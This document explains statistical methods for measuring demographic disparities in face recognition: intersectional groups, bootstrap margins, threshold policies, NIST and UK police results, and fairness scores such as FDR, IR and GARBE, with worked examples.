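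The second version fills part of this gap. *The Casual Conversations v2 Dataset* (Porgali, Albiero and colleagues, 2023) describes 26,467 videos of 5,567 people in Brazil, India, Indonesia, Mexico, the Philippines, the United States and Vietnam. Besides age and gender, participants could state their language or dialect, any disability and several other attributes. Annotators labelled skin tone on the Fitzpatrick and Monk scales. They labelled voice pitch from the sound alone, so that the speaker's appearance would not influence them.

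Groups here still differ in more than one way. The median participant is 25 in India and 34 in the United States, so comparing the two countries partly means comparing ages. Both versions remain in use. For example, *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models* (2026) uses them to test models that process images, sound and video.

### Combining attributes

In Gender Shades, the results for women and for darker skin already hinted at a problem, and combining them showed where it was concentrated. Sometimes the separate results give no hint at all. Suppose that four groups of equal size have these error rates:

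| | Lighter skin | Darker skin | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Women | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| All | 2% | 2% | 2% |

A system can make three times as many errors on darker-skinned men and lighter-skinned women as on everyone else, yet show no disparity when a tester compares women with men and then darker with lighter skin. Researchers call groups defined by several attributes at once *intersectional*.

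The number of intersectional groups grows quickly as attributes are added. Two sexes, ten Monk tones and three age bands make 60 groups. If the 5,567 people in the second Casual Conversations dataset were spread evenly among them, each group would have about 93. Testers often merge categories to avoid such small groups, as Buolamwini and Gebru did with the Fitzpatrick types. But merging can hide a disparity within the merged group, and it can improve a combined fairness score without any change to the system.

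### What chance alone can produce

Suppose a system makes no errors on a group of 150 people, each tested once. If its true error rate for that group were 2%, the probability of this result would be 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%, so the test cannot comfortably rule out a rate of 2%. As a rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors on *n* people, its true error rate could be as high as 3/*n*. Gender Shades included only about 27 lighter-skinned women from South Africa. None of the three programs made an error on them, but by this rule the true rates could have been as high as 11%.

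The main result of Gender Shades is much more reliable. IBM's error rate of 34.7% was measured on about 270 darker-skinned women, so its margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way. The gap between that rate and the 0.3% for lighter-skinned men is too large to be due to chance.

Small disparities between many groups are harder to interpret. If a system has a true error rate of 2% for each of eight groups of 200 people, each group should have four errors on average, but chance alone typically spreads the counts from about one to seven. The tester would see error rates from 0.5% to 3.5%, a sevenfold disparity, even though the true rate is the same for every group. Testing each group separately at the usual 5% significance level would still give a 34% chance (1 − 0.95⁸) of at least one false alarm, assuming the eight tests are independent.

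A small test can also miss a real disparity. A tester needs roughly 770 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 1% and 3%. At that size, the 60 groups in the earlier example would require about 46,000 people.

Testing each person several times helps less than it seems to, because someone whom a system rejects once is more likely to be rejected again. Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups*, give the variance of a measured false non-match rate (FNMR) as

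variance = π(1 − π) / (*nm*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

Here π is the FNMR, *n* is the number of people, *m* is the number of attempts by each person, and ρ is the correlation between one person's attempts. If 200 people make ten attempts each and ρ is 0.2, the term in square brackets is 2.8, so the 2,000 attempts provide about as much information as single attempts by 714 different people.

### Bootstrap tests

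Many testers estimate the uncertainty in error rates with a bootstrap. A computer draws people at random from the test, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new sample as large as the original. Some people appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the error rates and repeats the process many times. The spread of the results indicates how much the rates might have varied with different participants.

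Schuckers and colleagues use the bootstrap to test whether groups have different FNMRs. One version produces a single verdict on whether at least one group differs. They offer a simpler version for policymakers and the public:

1. Calculate the overall FNMR and the FNMR of each group.
2. Draw a new sample of people from each group, keeping all of a person's attempts together.
3. Shift the new group rates so that they vary around the overall rate, as they would if the groups' true rates were equal.
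4. Record the largest distance between any group's shifted rate and the overall rate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, and choose a margin that the largest distance rarely exceeds.

With an overall FNMR of 10% and a margin of three percentage points, a group counts as different if its measured rate is below 7% or above 13%. The margin comes from the largest distance in each round, so it accounts for the tester looking at many groups at once.

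People belong to several groups at once, such as a sex, a race and an age band. *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates* (Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to these overlapping groups. One simulation used 13 overlapping categories, ten attempts per person and an overall FNMR of 2.5%. The margin was 3.5 percentage points with 400 people and 1.8 points with 1,200. With 400 people, a group's FNMR would have to exceed 6%, more than twice the overall rate, to count as different.

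Ratios were even less reliable. With 400 people, the equivalent margin for a ratio was a factor of more than 500, because some categories had almost no errors to divide by.

Schuckers and colleagues also tried the method on police photographs of 13,160 people. The overall FNMR was 2.96% and the margin was 0.94 points. The rates for women (5.66%) and white people (5.30%) exceeded the overall rate by more than the margin. This analysis considered sex, race and age one at a time, so it would have missed the pattern in the four-group example above. The tester can apply the same method to intersectional groups, but needs enough people in each.

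Conti and Clémençon (2022), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Similarity Scoring*, warn that an ordinary bootstrap can badly underestimate false non-matches in face recognition. The version they criticize keeps every person but resamples each person's photographs, so the same photograph can appear twice. The system then compares that photograph with its own copy and finds a perfect match.

For someone with four photographs, a quarter of the redrawn pairs will, on average, match a photograph against its own copy. These comparisons never fail, so if the measured FNMR is 4%, the bootstrap results will centre on 3%. Conti and Clémençon found that the resulting confidence bands often failed to contain even the rate measured in the original test. They correct this by measuring how far each bootstrap result falls from the artificially low centre and applying those distances to the original rate. Schuckers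 and colleagues' method avoids the problem because it redraws whole people, together with the recorded results of their attempts.

Conti and Clémençon also show why a ranking needs a measure of uncertainty. They split one set of photographs into two halves, with every person in both, and compared two face recognition models. One model did better on the first half and the other on the second.

*Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026) notes that redrawing pairs of photographs as if they were unrelated can understate the uncertainty, because the same people appear in many pairs. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) redraws people instead and recalculates the threshold each time, since a threshold chosen from the test data is also uncertain.

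### A test of remote identity checks

The US General Services Administration worked with researchers at Clarkson University and elsewhere to apply these methods to five commercial identity checks. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for 3,991 people, who used their own phones to photograph an identity document and take a selfie. Participants reported their own age, gender, race or ethnicity, and skin tone on the Monk scale.

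The study measured how often each system rejected a genuine user, whether the fault lay in the face matching, the document check or another step. It called a system inequitable if any group's rate fell outside the system's average plus or minus a bootstrap margin. The systems have invented names:

| System | Genuine users rejected | Margin (percentage points) | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
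| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 | None |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 | None |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 | Asian American and Pacific Islander people (rejected less) |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 | Black people and people with Monk tones 7 to 10 (rejected more) |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 | None |

A system can treat groups equally and still treat them all badly, as Hedgehog did by rejecting more than half of all genuine users. A more basic weakness is that the approach counts a lack of evidence for a disparity as equity. Badger could have rejected 7% of one group and 22% of another and still passed. A study with fewer people would have had wider margins, making it easier for every system to pass.

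This matters most for people with darker skin. Only 576 participants reported Monk tones 7 to 10. Fatima and colleagues note that Hedgehog, Wombat and Badger all had rejection rates close to the upper limit for this group. Including Dingo, four of the five systems had high rates for the group. The results are not independent, because the same people tried every system, but they are a good reason to repeat the test with more darker-skinned participants. The study also left out people who gave up before trying all five systems, and those people may have had more trouble with the technology.

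To show that groups fare about equally, a tester should set the largest acceptable gap in advance and recruit enough people to rule out a larger one.

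## Comparing face recognition errors across groups

Even after a tester has chosen the groups, the measured disparity depends on the threshold, which pairs of people the test compares, and whether the system checks one claimed identity or searches a database. How much the disparity matters depends on what the system is for.

### Who bears each error

When a phone fails to recognize its owner, the owner can try again or type a passcode. A false match is worse because it opens the phone to someone else. In *Face Recognition*, a talk about NIST's tests, Grother (2026) cites Apple's figure of about one false match in a million for Face ID. Apple says the risk is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13.

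NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) compares three other uses. If a pharmacy checks faces before dispensing drugs, a high false match rate (FMR) for one group harms some pharmacists, because it makes prescription fraud easier. If an airline checks faces at boarding, the same disparity mainly harms the airline and the immigration records. If a stadium scans the crowd for banned people, the disparity harms bystanders, because guards may throw them out or detain them by mistake.

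A false non-match can benefit the person in the photograph. Someone who was refused a visa and reapplies under another name gains if a search misses the old photograph, and a criminal gains if the police fail to match their picture.

The same system can therefore be fair in one use and unfair in another. The system at the airport gate in the earlier example rejects genuine travellers equally often in both groups, but in a police search it would falsely match innocent people in group B about four times as often as those in group A. A different system might have equal FMRs but reject 1% of genuine travellers in group A and 4% in group B, which would make it less fair at the gate. In a police search, it would falsely match innocent people equally often in both groups, though the police would miss more culprits from group B.

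### Four threshold policies

Suppose the gate's similarity scores run from 0 to 100 and its operator wants an FMR of 0.1%. The operator has to decide whose FMR that should be. In this invented example, group B's FMR is four times group A's at every threshold:

| Policy | Threshold | FMR, A | FMR, B | FNMR, A | FNMR, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall FMR of 0.1% | 70 | 0.04% | 0.16% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
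| Reference group A at 0.1% | 66 | 0.10% | 0.40% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Worst group at 0.1% | 72 | 0.025% | 0.10% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Each group at 0.1% | 66 for A, 72 for B | 0.10% | 0.10% | 1.5% | 2.3% |

*One global threshold* meets the target on average, but group B's FMR is above the target. The result also depends on who took part in the test. If 90% of the comparisons had come from group A, the overall FMR at a threshold of 70 would have been only 0.052%. The operator could then have lowered the threshold, giving both groups more false matches.

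*Setting the threshold on a reference group* makes disparities easy to see, because every other group's false match rate can be expressed as a multiple of a known rate. In its search tests, NIST sets each algorithm's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who aren't in the database return a false match. In a working system, setting the threshold this way doesn't control the rate for anyone outside the reference group. An operator may also adopt this policy unknowingly. NIST warns that developers often recommend thresholds based on their own trials, whose participants may differ from the people the system will be used on.

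Setting the threshold by the worst group's FMR keeps every group within the target, and NIST recommends this for searches, but it also causes more false non-matches for everyone. The ratio between the groups' FMRs is still four, so a tester who reported only ratios would see no improvement, even though group B has 38% fewer false matches than under the global threshold.

Using a separate threshold for each group removes the disparity in false matches but creates one in false non-matches. It also requires identifying each person's group. A border gate could read a traveller's age and sex from the passport, but a system monitoring a crowd would have to estimate them. NIST says systems use a single threshold because they usually can't adjust it to the person in the photograph.

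### Why per-group results can mislead

Many research papers use a separate threshold for each group only when reporting results. They find the threshold that gives each group its highest accuracy, then compare those accuracies. Linghu, Mohammad and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Face Recognition via Demographic-based Supervised Contrastive Learning*, say that most papers still do this and "strongly discourage" it. They object that a deployed system applies one threshold to everyone, so the reported results look fairer than the system would be in practice.

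A disparity can disappear when each group has its own threshold. Suppose all of group B's scores, for matching and non-matching pairs alike, are five points higher than group A's. The system separates matching from non-matching pairs equally well in both groups, so accuracy is the same at each group's best threshold. But at any shared threshold, group B has more false matches and group A has more false non-matches. Kotwal and Marcel cite research that found a similar pattern in real systems, which needed higher thresholds for East Asian faces to reach comparable false acceptance rates.

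Per-group accuracy helps a developer find the source of a disparity. If it is equal across groups, the disparity probably arises because the groups' scores are misaligned. If it is lower for one group, the system is worse at telling that group's members apart. But per-group accuracy doesn't show how often people will encounter an error. Linghu and colleagues also report per-group accuracies so that readers can compare their method with earlier ones, but they base their main analysis on a global threshold, as the international standard recommends.

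### Which impostors to compare

A false match rate also depends on how the tester pairs different people. Two young women from the same country are more likely to look alike than a young woman and an old man from different continents. For its one-to-one tests, NIST calculates each group's false match rate only from pairs of people of the same sex, age group and region of birth.

Grother's results for a 2023 algorithm by the company Innovatrics, tested on men aged 20 to 35, show how much the choice matters. The algorithm falsely matched two men born in Ghana about once in 1,550 comparisons. The rate was about one in 8,500 when one man was born in Ghana and the other in Kenya, and one in a million or lower when one was born in Ghana and the other in Poland.

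Including pairs of people who are easy to tell apart makes a system look more secure. Suppose a test has four groups of equal size, with an FMR of 0.1% within each group and 0.001% between groups. If the tester pairs people at random, only a quarter of the pairs come from within one group, and the overall FMR is about 0.026%. A thief choosing among stolen passports would pick one whose owner looks similar, so the 0.1% rate is a better guide to the gate's security. Random pairs are more relevant to a lost phone, which anyone might pick up.

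Public test sets differ in the same way. According to Linghu and colleagues, Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) uses the most difficult pairs of different people within each ethnic group, while Balanced Faces in the Wild uses random pairs by default. FMRs from the two sets are therefore not comparable.

### Searching a database

One-to-one matching compares a face with a single claimed identity. One-to-many matching searches a database for anyone who looks similar enough. A person who is not in the database must avoid a false match with everyone who is. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

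FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

where *N* is the number of faces on file and FPIR is the false positive identification rate, the share of searches for absent people that return someone. Small rates grow quickly:

| Faces on file | FPIR if the FMR is 1 in 1,000,000 | FPIR if the FMR is 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 63.2% | Almost 100% |

With 10,000 faces on file, a tenfold disparity in FMR produces a disparity of nearly ten to one in the share of searches that return at least one wrong person. With a million faces, that disparity is only 1.6 to one, because almost every search for the worse-served group returns a wrong person. The larger system is not fairer, since it still returns an average of ten wrong people per search for that group and one for the other.

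The number of searches matters too. NIST gives the example of a casino with 500 known cheats on file, an FMR of one in a million and 10,000 visitors a day. The chance of a false match is one in 2,000 per visitor, so the casino would have about five false alerts a day. In a real case, the US Federal Trade Commission said that face recognition in Rite Aid pharmacies had produced thousands of false matches.

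Because most false matches occur within a group, the make-up of the database affects the disparity between groups. In another of NIST's examples, a database holds 20,000 women and 80,000 men, and the FMR is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men and zero between the sexes. The FPIR is then about 18% for women and 0.8% for men. Adding more women would raise the women's rate even if the algorithm stayed the same.

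The formula does not work for every product. Some algorithms adjust each score based on the other scores in the search, and others use an index instead of comparing the face with every entry. NIST has found that some algorithms keep their FPIR roughly constant as the database grows, so testers have to measure search errors directly.

### When a person reviews the results

Police investigators often search without a similarity threshold, so the system returns a fixed number of candidates, perhaps eight, however poor the resemblance. If the person they are looking for isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, and the false positive identification rate (FPIR) is therefore 100% for every group. The system is equal by that measure, but its effect on innocent people depends on whether a human reviewer rejects the candidates.

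Human reviewers do not reliably catch mistaken matches. Grother says that algorithms are far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, untrained or looking at an unfamiliar demographic group. The talk includes the cases of Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police arrested after mistaken matches. A test of the algorithm alone would miss any disparity that reviewers add.

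### NIST's results from 2019 to 2026

NIST (2019) tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. *NIST Releases First of-its-Kind Report Detailing Demographic Differences in Face Recognition Algorithms* calls this the first study to measure demographic differences in one-to-many searches. False matches were generally more common for women, for people from East Asia and Africa, and for the oldest and youngest people. Some algorithms developed in Asia were exceptions.

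In searches of 1.6 million American police photographs, African American women had higher rates of false matches. But this was not true of every algorithm, and the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate (Price, 2019, *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition*).

Industry groups argued that the disparities were less serious than they sounded. The Security Industry Association's *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics* cites an algorithm with a false match rate of 0.1% for Black women, ten times the rate for white men, and points out that even the higher rate is only one in a thousand. That may be reassuring for unlocking a phone, but at these rates, a search of 10,000 people of the same race and sex would return an average of ten false matches for a Black woman and one for a white man.

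The think tank ITIF's *The Critics Were Wrong* reports that five of the 17 most accurate algorithms wrongly rejected fewer than 1% of people in every group. This is good news for people who use face recognition to prove their identity. It doesn't address the concern about police searches, because wrongful rejections are false non-matches, and the larger disparities were in false matches.

NIST has continued testing, and its more recent one-to-one results show how much an overall rate can hide. Grother presented figures in June 2026 for the same 2023 Innovatrics algorithm, with one threshold set for a nominal FMR of about one in 33,000:

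| Group | False matches within the group |
|---|---|
| Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 1 in 16,000 |
| Kenyan women aged 20 or under | 1 in 200 |
| Nigerian women over 65 | 1 in 72 |

The highest of these rates is more than 200 times the lowest. The figures are for one three-year-old algorithm, so they do not show what the best current products can do. But Singal (2026) reported in September, in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, that the disparities remained in NIST's latest results.

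For searches, NIST uses a database of about 350,000 people from eight groups, defined by sex and four regions of birth. With one algorithm, East Asian women have about 200 times as many false positives as East European women. With another, no group has more than three times the rate of East European women. The differences between groups therefore depend on which algorithm a buyer chooses, and a general statement about face recognition may not apply to it.

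Part of the 200-fold disparity arises because the database contains more East Asian women (94,115) than East European women (27,994). Dividing each group's FPIR by its number of people on file, as NIST does to estimate the underlying FMR, reduces the disparity to about 60-fold. NIST warns that the search figures are useful for comparing algorithms on this database but do not apply to other databases.

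Disparities in false non-matches are generally much smaller, and they don't always affect the same groups. Men are usually easier to recognize than women, but Grother reports the opposite for teenagers. A 2024 algorithm from Clearview AI missed 22.3% of males and 15.5% of females when it searched for people ten years after a first photograph taken in their early teens.

NIST's two one-to-one tables also use different settings. NIST calculates FMRs from pairs of high-quality portraits, at an overall FMR of 0.00003. It calculates FNMRs by comparing portraits with lower-quality airport photographs, at an overall FMR of 0.00001. An algorithm's figures from the two tables therefore don't describe its performance at a single setting.

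### Amazon's reply to its critics

In 2019, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini published a follow-up to Gender Shades that included Amazon's Rekognition service. The service misclassified the gender of 31% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men. Amazon replied that the researchers had used an outdated version, tested facial analysis rather than face recognition, and ignored the 99% confidence threshold the company recommended for police work. Amazon said its own test at that threshold, on politicians' portraits and a million other faces, had produced no false matches.

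Amazon was right that guessing someone's gender and matching two photographs are different tasks, and NIST also complains that press coverage confuses them. But Amazon's matching test therefore did not answer the audit, because a service can make no false matches and still get women's gender wrong. With a confidence threshold on its gender guesses, the service would have withheld uncertain answers. If it withheld more of them for darker-skinned women, the disparity would have been in missing answers instead of wrong ones.

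The threshold mattered more in a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). The ACLU searched 25,000 arrest photographs for the 535 members of the US Congress and falsely matched 28 of them, a disproportionate number of whom were people of colour. It used Rekognition's default threshold of 80%, and Amazon objected that police should use a much higher one.

The 28 matches amount to about one false match per 480,000 comparisons, which would sound excellent in a one-to-one test. A higher threshold would have reduced the number, but whether the ACLU's setting was unrealistic depends on the settings customers used. Judging a product by its vendor's recommended setting is fair only if customers follow the recommendation, and a sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition told Gizmodo in 2019 that it did not set a confidence threshold at all.

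### Police face searches in the UK

In 2023, the UK's National Physical Laboratory published tests of the live face recognition system used by the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police. At a threshold of 0.6 and with 10,000 people on the watchlist, about one passer-by in 6,000 set off a false alert. With 1,000 people on the list, the rate was one in 60,000, as the search formula would predict. The laboratory found no statistically significant difference between ethnic groups at that threshold, but at lower thresholds Black people set off significantly more false alerts.

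A high threshold reduces false alerts, but it leaves testers with too few to measure a disparity well. The Metropolitan Police reported ten false alerts from more than three million faces in the year to September 2025. Eight of the ten were for Black people. The force does not know the ethnicity of everyone its cameras scanned, so nobody can calculate a false alert rate for each group. Chance alone would make eight or more of the ten false alerts fall on Black people about 5% of the time if half of those scanned were Black, and about 0.3% of the time if a third were.

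The laboratory found a much clearer disparity in a different system, which searches photographs in the Police National Database after a crime. According to results the Home Office released in December 2025, the FPIR at one setting was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Among Black people, the rate was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women.

The Guardian reported that police chiefs had raised the threshold after learning of the problem in 2024, then reversed the decision when forces complained of losing leads. The share of searches that returned a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. Some of the missing matches would have been wrong, so the fall doesn't show how many real suspects the police lost. To compare the two thresholds, the police would need to know how many correct and incorrect candidates each removed for each group.

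### Face matching by multimodal models

General-purpose AI models that accept both images and text can also compare faces. Öztürk, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2026), in *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs*, tested nine open models that are small by current standards (2 to 8 billion parameters). They showed each model two photographs and asked it to rate, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that both showed the same person. One model gave only two different scores, so the researchers excluded it from the analysis.

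They measured accuracy by the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the FMR and FNMR are equal. On IJB-C, a test set that often has many images of each person, the best model was FaceLLM-8B, which its developers had trained further on faces. Its EER was 5.1%, compared with 8.5% for the next best and more than 30% for the two weakest. All the models were much less accurate than a dedicated face recognition system.

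As with the Hedgehog identity check, a weak model can look fair because it makes many errors for every group. Qwen2-VL-2B had an equal error rate of 33.7%, not far from the 50% expected from guessing, but in relative terms its false match rates (FMRs) were more equal across ethnic groups than FaceLLM-8B's. In percentage points, FaceLLM-8B had the smallest disparity of any model, with two points between its highest and lowest group FMRs. The ranking depends on whether the tester uses a relative or an absolute measure, and neither shows whether a model is accurate enough to use.

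Öztürk and colleagues also found that white people had the highest EER in five of the eight remaining models on IJB-C, unlike in many dedicated systems. But each group's EER is calculated at that group's own threshold, so it has the same weakness that Linghu and colleagues criticize in per-group accuracy. The result shows that these models had more trouble telling white people apart in this test, but not which group would have the most false matches at a shared threshold.

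On RFW, FaceLLM-8B's EER rose to 29.5%. Öztürk and colleagues attribute the poorer results to RFW having fewer images of each person, which gives the models less to average over. RFW's deliberately difficult pairs probably also contributed.

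## Combining group error rates into one fairness score

A test of 126 face recognition algorithms on eight groups produces 2,016 error rates, because each algorithm has a false match rate (FMR) and a false non-match rate (FNMR) for every group. A summary score reduces each algorithm's 16 rates to one number, so that a buyer can rank the algorithms or a regulator can set a pass mark. Researchers have proposed many formulas for this score, and two formulas can rank the same algorithms in opposite orders.

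### Differences, ratios and Gini coefficients

The three best-known scores all measure how far apart the groups' FMRs are and how far apart their FNMRs are, then combine the two results using a weight, α, between 0 and 1. A higher α makes differences in FMR count for more.

The oldest is the *Fairness Discrepancy Rate* (FDR), which de Freitas Pereira and Marcel (2020), in *Fairness in Biometrics*, introduced as the first such score for biometric systems. It uses differences:

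FDR = 1 − [α × (highest FMR − lowest FMR) + (1 − α) × (highest FNMR − lowest FNMR)]

An FDR of 1 means that every group has the same error rates. Scientists at NIST proposed the *Inequity Rate* (IR) in 2021, using ratios instead:

IR = (highest FMR / lowest FMR)ᵅ × (highest FNMR / lowest FNMR)¹⁻ᵅ

Equal error rates give an IR of 1, and larger disparities give higher scores, with no upper limit. In 2022, Howard and colleagues added the *Gini Aggregation Rate for Biometric Equitability* (GARBE):

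GARBE = α × G(FMR) + (1 − α) × G(FNMR)

G is the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. For *n* groups with error rates *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and an average rate of x̄,

G = *n* / (*n* − 1) × (sum of |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| over all *i* and *j*) / (2*n*²x̄)

The Gini coefficient uses every group's error rate, whereas FDR and IR use only the highest and lowest. It is 0 if all groups have the same rate and 1 if a single group has all the errors. The factor *n* / (*n* − 1) corrects the ordinary coefficient, which is too low when there are few groups. With two groups, the corrected coefficient is the difference between their rates divided by the sum.

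### Two systems ranked in opposite orders

Suppose a buyer has these results for two systems:

| | FMR, group 1 | FMR, group 2 | FNMR, group 1 | FNMR, group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 0.01% | 0.10% | 2% | 2% |
| System B | 0.01% | 0.02% | 2% | 4% |

With α set to 0.5, the scores are:

| | System A | System B | Fairer system |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDR (higher is fairer) | 0.9996 | 0.9900 | A |
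| IR (lower is fairer) | 3.16 | 2.00 | B |
| GARBE (lower is fairer) | 0.41 | 0.33 | B |

FDR subtracts one group's error rate from another's, so large rates dominate it. System A's groups differ only in false matches, by 0.09 percentage points, which lowers its FDR by 0.00045. System B's groups differ by 2 percentage points in false non-matches, which lowers its FDR by 0.01, about 22 times as much.

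The other two scores, IR and GARBE, measure relative differences between the groups. System A's FMR is ten times as high in group 2 as in group 1, and its FNMRs are equal, so its IR is √10, or 3.16. System B's FMR and FNMR each differ by a factor of two, so its IR is √2 × √2 = 2. For GARBE, the Gini coefficient of A's FMRs is 0.09 / 0.11 = 0.82, and that of its FNMRs is 0. With α = 0.5, A's GARBE is therefore 0.41. Both of B's coefficients are 0.33, so its GARBE is also 0.33.

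Which system is fairer again depends on whether it is used at the airport gate or in a police search. If 10,000 genuine travellers from each group use the gate, System A wrongly rejects 200 from each group, while System B wrongly rejects 200 from group 1 and 400 from group 2. In a search of 10,000 strangers from the suspect's own group, on average System A returns one wrong person for group 1 and ten for group 2, while System B returns one for group 1 and two for group 2.

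The weight α is supposed to reflect such differences between uses, but the same weight has a different effect in each formula. System A scores better than System B on FDR when α is below about 0.96, on GARBE only when it is below 0.41, and on IR only when it is below 0.30. A buyer who chose 0.35 would therefore find A fairer by FDR and GARBE but B fairer by IR.

None of the three fairness scores shows whether the same group has the higher rate of both errors. System B has higher rates of both on group 2. If its FNMRs were swapped, to 4% for group 1 and 2% for group 2, each group would have the higher rate of one kind of error, but all three scores would stay the same. The likely fault would also change, from poor separation of group 2's members to match scores that are misaligned between the groups.

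Relative scores can also get worse when a system improves. If System A's FMR for group 1 fell from one in 10,000 to one in 50,000 and nothing else changed, nobody would face more errors. Yet its IR would rise from 3.16 to 7.07 and its GARBE from 0.41 to 0.48, while its FDR would barely change.

### Other ways to summarize the gaps

NIST has often divided the worst group's rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates instead of by the lowest rate. (The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product.) If seven groups have an FMR of 0.1% and one has an FMR of 0.001%, the highest rate is 100 times the lowest but only 1.8 times the geometric mean. So one unusually low rate, which may be due to luck, affects the ratio much less. But if any group has no errors, the geometric mean is zero and the ratio is undefined.

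The *mean absolute percentage error* (MAPE) measures how far each group's FMR is from a target set by policy, as a percentage of the target, and averages the results. It penalizes rates below the target as well as above it, on the reasoning that an unnecessarily low FMR tends to cause more false non-matches. With a target of 0.1%, System A has a MAPE of 45% and System B has one of 85%, so A looks fairer, even though B has fewer false matches in group 2 and no more in group 1. Lowering the target to 0.02% reverses the ranking, with a MAPE of 225% for A and 25% for B.

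The *sum of group error differences* compares each group with the system's overall rates:

|1 − group FMR / overall FMR| + |1 − group FNMR / overall FNMR|

Its designers calculate it at the threshold where the overall FMR and FNMR are equal. Applying the same formula to Systems A and B, with groups of equal size and only within-group comparisons, gives 0.82 for each group in A and 0.67 for each group in B. B scores better, as it does on IR and GARBE, because all three measures use relative differences.

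Some researchers avoid thresholds altogether and compare the similarity scores themselves. *D-prime* measures how well a system separates same-person from different-person scores:

d′ = |average same-person score − average different-person score| / √[(σ₁² + σ₂²) / 2]

where σ₁ and σ₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of scores. A tester can calculate d′ for each group and compare the results. However, this does not detect misaligned scores. Suppose that same-person scores average 90 and different-person scores 30 in one group, the averages in another group are 95 and 35, and every standard deviation is 10. Then d′ is 6 in both groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a shared threshold of 65 gives FMRs of about 0.02% and 0.13%, nearly a sixfold disparity. Using d′ to compare the two groups' different-person scores with each other would reveal the shift.

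Two groups can also have similar average scores but different extreme scores, and most errors in a good system come from the extremes. The *Comprehensive Equity Index* (CEI) therefore compares the groups' scores separately in the tails and in the centre of their distributions, then combines the two results with weights. This makes it more sensitive to disparities in very accurate systems, but someone still has to choose the weights.

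### The audit of 126 algorithms

Howard and colleagues tested FDR and IR on real results before proposing GARBE. They copied by hand the error rates that NIST had published in 2019 for 126 algorithms, measured on American police photographs of eight groups defined by race and sex. With α at 0.5, the scores were distributed like this:

| | Possible range | Results for the 126 algorithms |
|---|---|---|
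| FDR | 0 to 1 | More than 95% between 0.9 and 1 |
| IR | 1 upwards | 2.4 to 26.4 |
| GARBE | 0 to 1 | 0.165 to 0.618 |

Almost every algorithm therefore looked nearly perfect on FDR. Even a very unequal system can score fairly well. De Freitas Pereira and Marcel invented such a system to illustrate unfairness. At one threshold, it rejected 11% of genuine users in the best-served group and 61% in the worst-served, but its FDR was still 0.75. With α at 0.5, a system would score 0 only if it made every possible error of each kind for one group and none for another.

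FDR was also almost unaffected by false matches. In one algorithm's results, the groups' FNMRs ranged from 1.29% to 6.54%, but their FMRs ranged only from 0.001% to about 0.05%. In the typical algorithm, the disparity in false matches did not contribute half of the FDR penalty until α reached 0.99. A buyer who set α to 0.9 to emphasize false matches would still be ranking algorithms mostly by their false non-matches. Howard and colleagues advise setting α above 0.99 if false matches matter.

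IR responded to the weight much more evenly, but it has no upper limit, so a score such as 10 is hard to interpret. GARBE scores covered about half of their possible range. The median Gini coefficient was 0.74 for false matches and 0.33 for false non-matches, so even with equal weights (α = 0.5), false matches contribute more than twice as much to a typical score.

Howard and colleagues propose three criteria for a usable score:

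1. The contributions of false matches and false non-matches should make intuitive sense with ordinary weights and realistic error rates.
2. The score should have recognizable reference points, such as a minimum and a maximum.
3. Testers should be able to calculate it when a group has no errors.

FDR fails the first criterion. IR fails the second, and it fails the third because a group with no errors makes its denominator zero. GARBE meets all three, but the same researchers wrote the criteria and designed the score, which weakens the result as evidence for GARBE.

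A score can also meet the third criterion without giving sensible results. If one of two groups has no false matches, the Gini coefficient for false matches is 1, the worst possible value, whether the other group has one false match in a million comparisons or one in ten. If no group has any errors, the formula divides zero by zero. The criteria concern how easy a score is to read, so a score could meet them all without reflecting the harm that errors cause.

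### How the choice of groups changes the score

A tester can improve a GARBE score by merging groups. Howard and colleagues give the example of three groups with 5, 5 and 10 errors, which have a Gini coefficient of 0.25. Merging the first two leaves two groups with 10 errors each and a coefficient of 0.

This example uses counts of errors, but GARBE uses rates, so merging groups affects it differently. If three equally large groups had error rates of 5%, 5% and 10%, merging the first two would leave rates of 5% and 10%, and the coefficient would rise to 0.33. A tester could hide a disparity in rates by merging the best-served group with the worst-served. Three equally large groups with rates of 2%, 5% and 8% have a coefficient of 0.40, but merging the first and last gives two rates of 5% and a coefficient of 0. The same merger would reduce the difference between the highest and lowest rates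 to 0 and bring their ratio to 1. Howard and colleagues recommend reporting the grouping variables and the size of each group, which would let readers notice such a merger.

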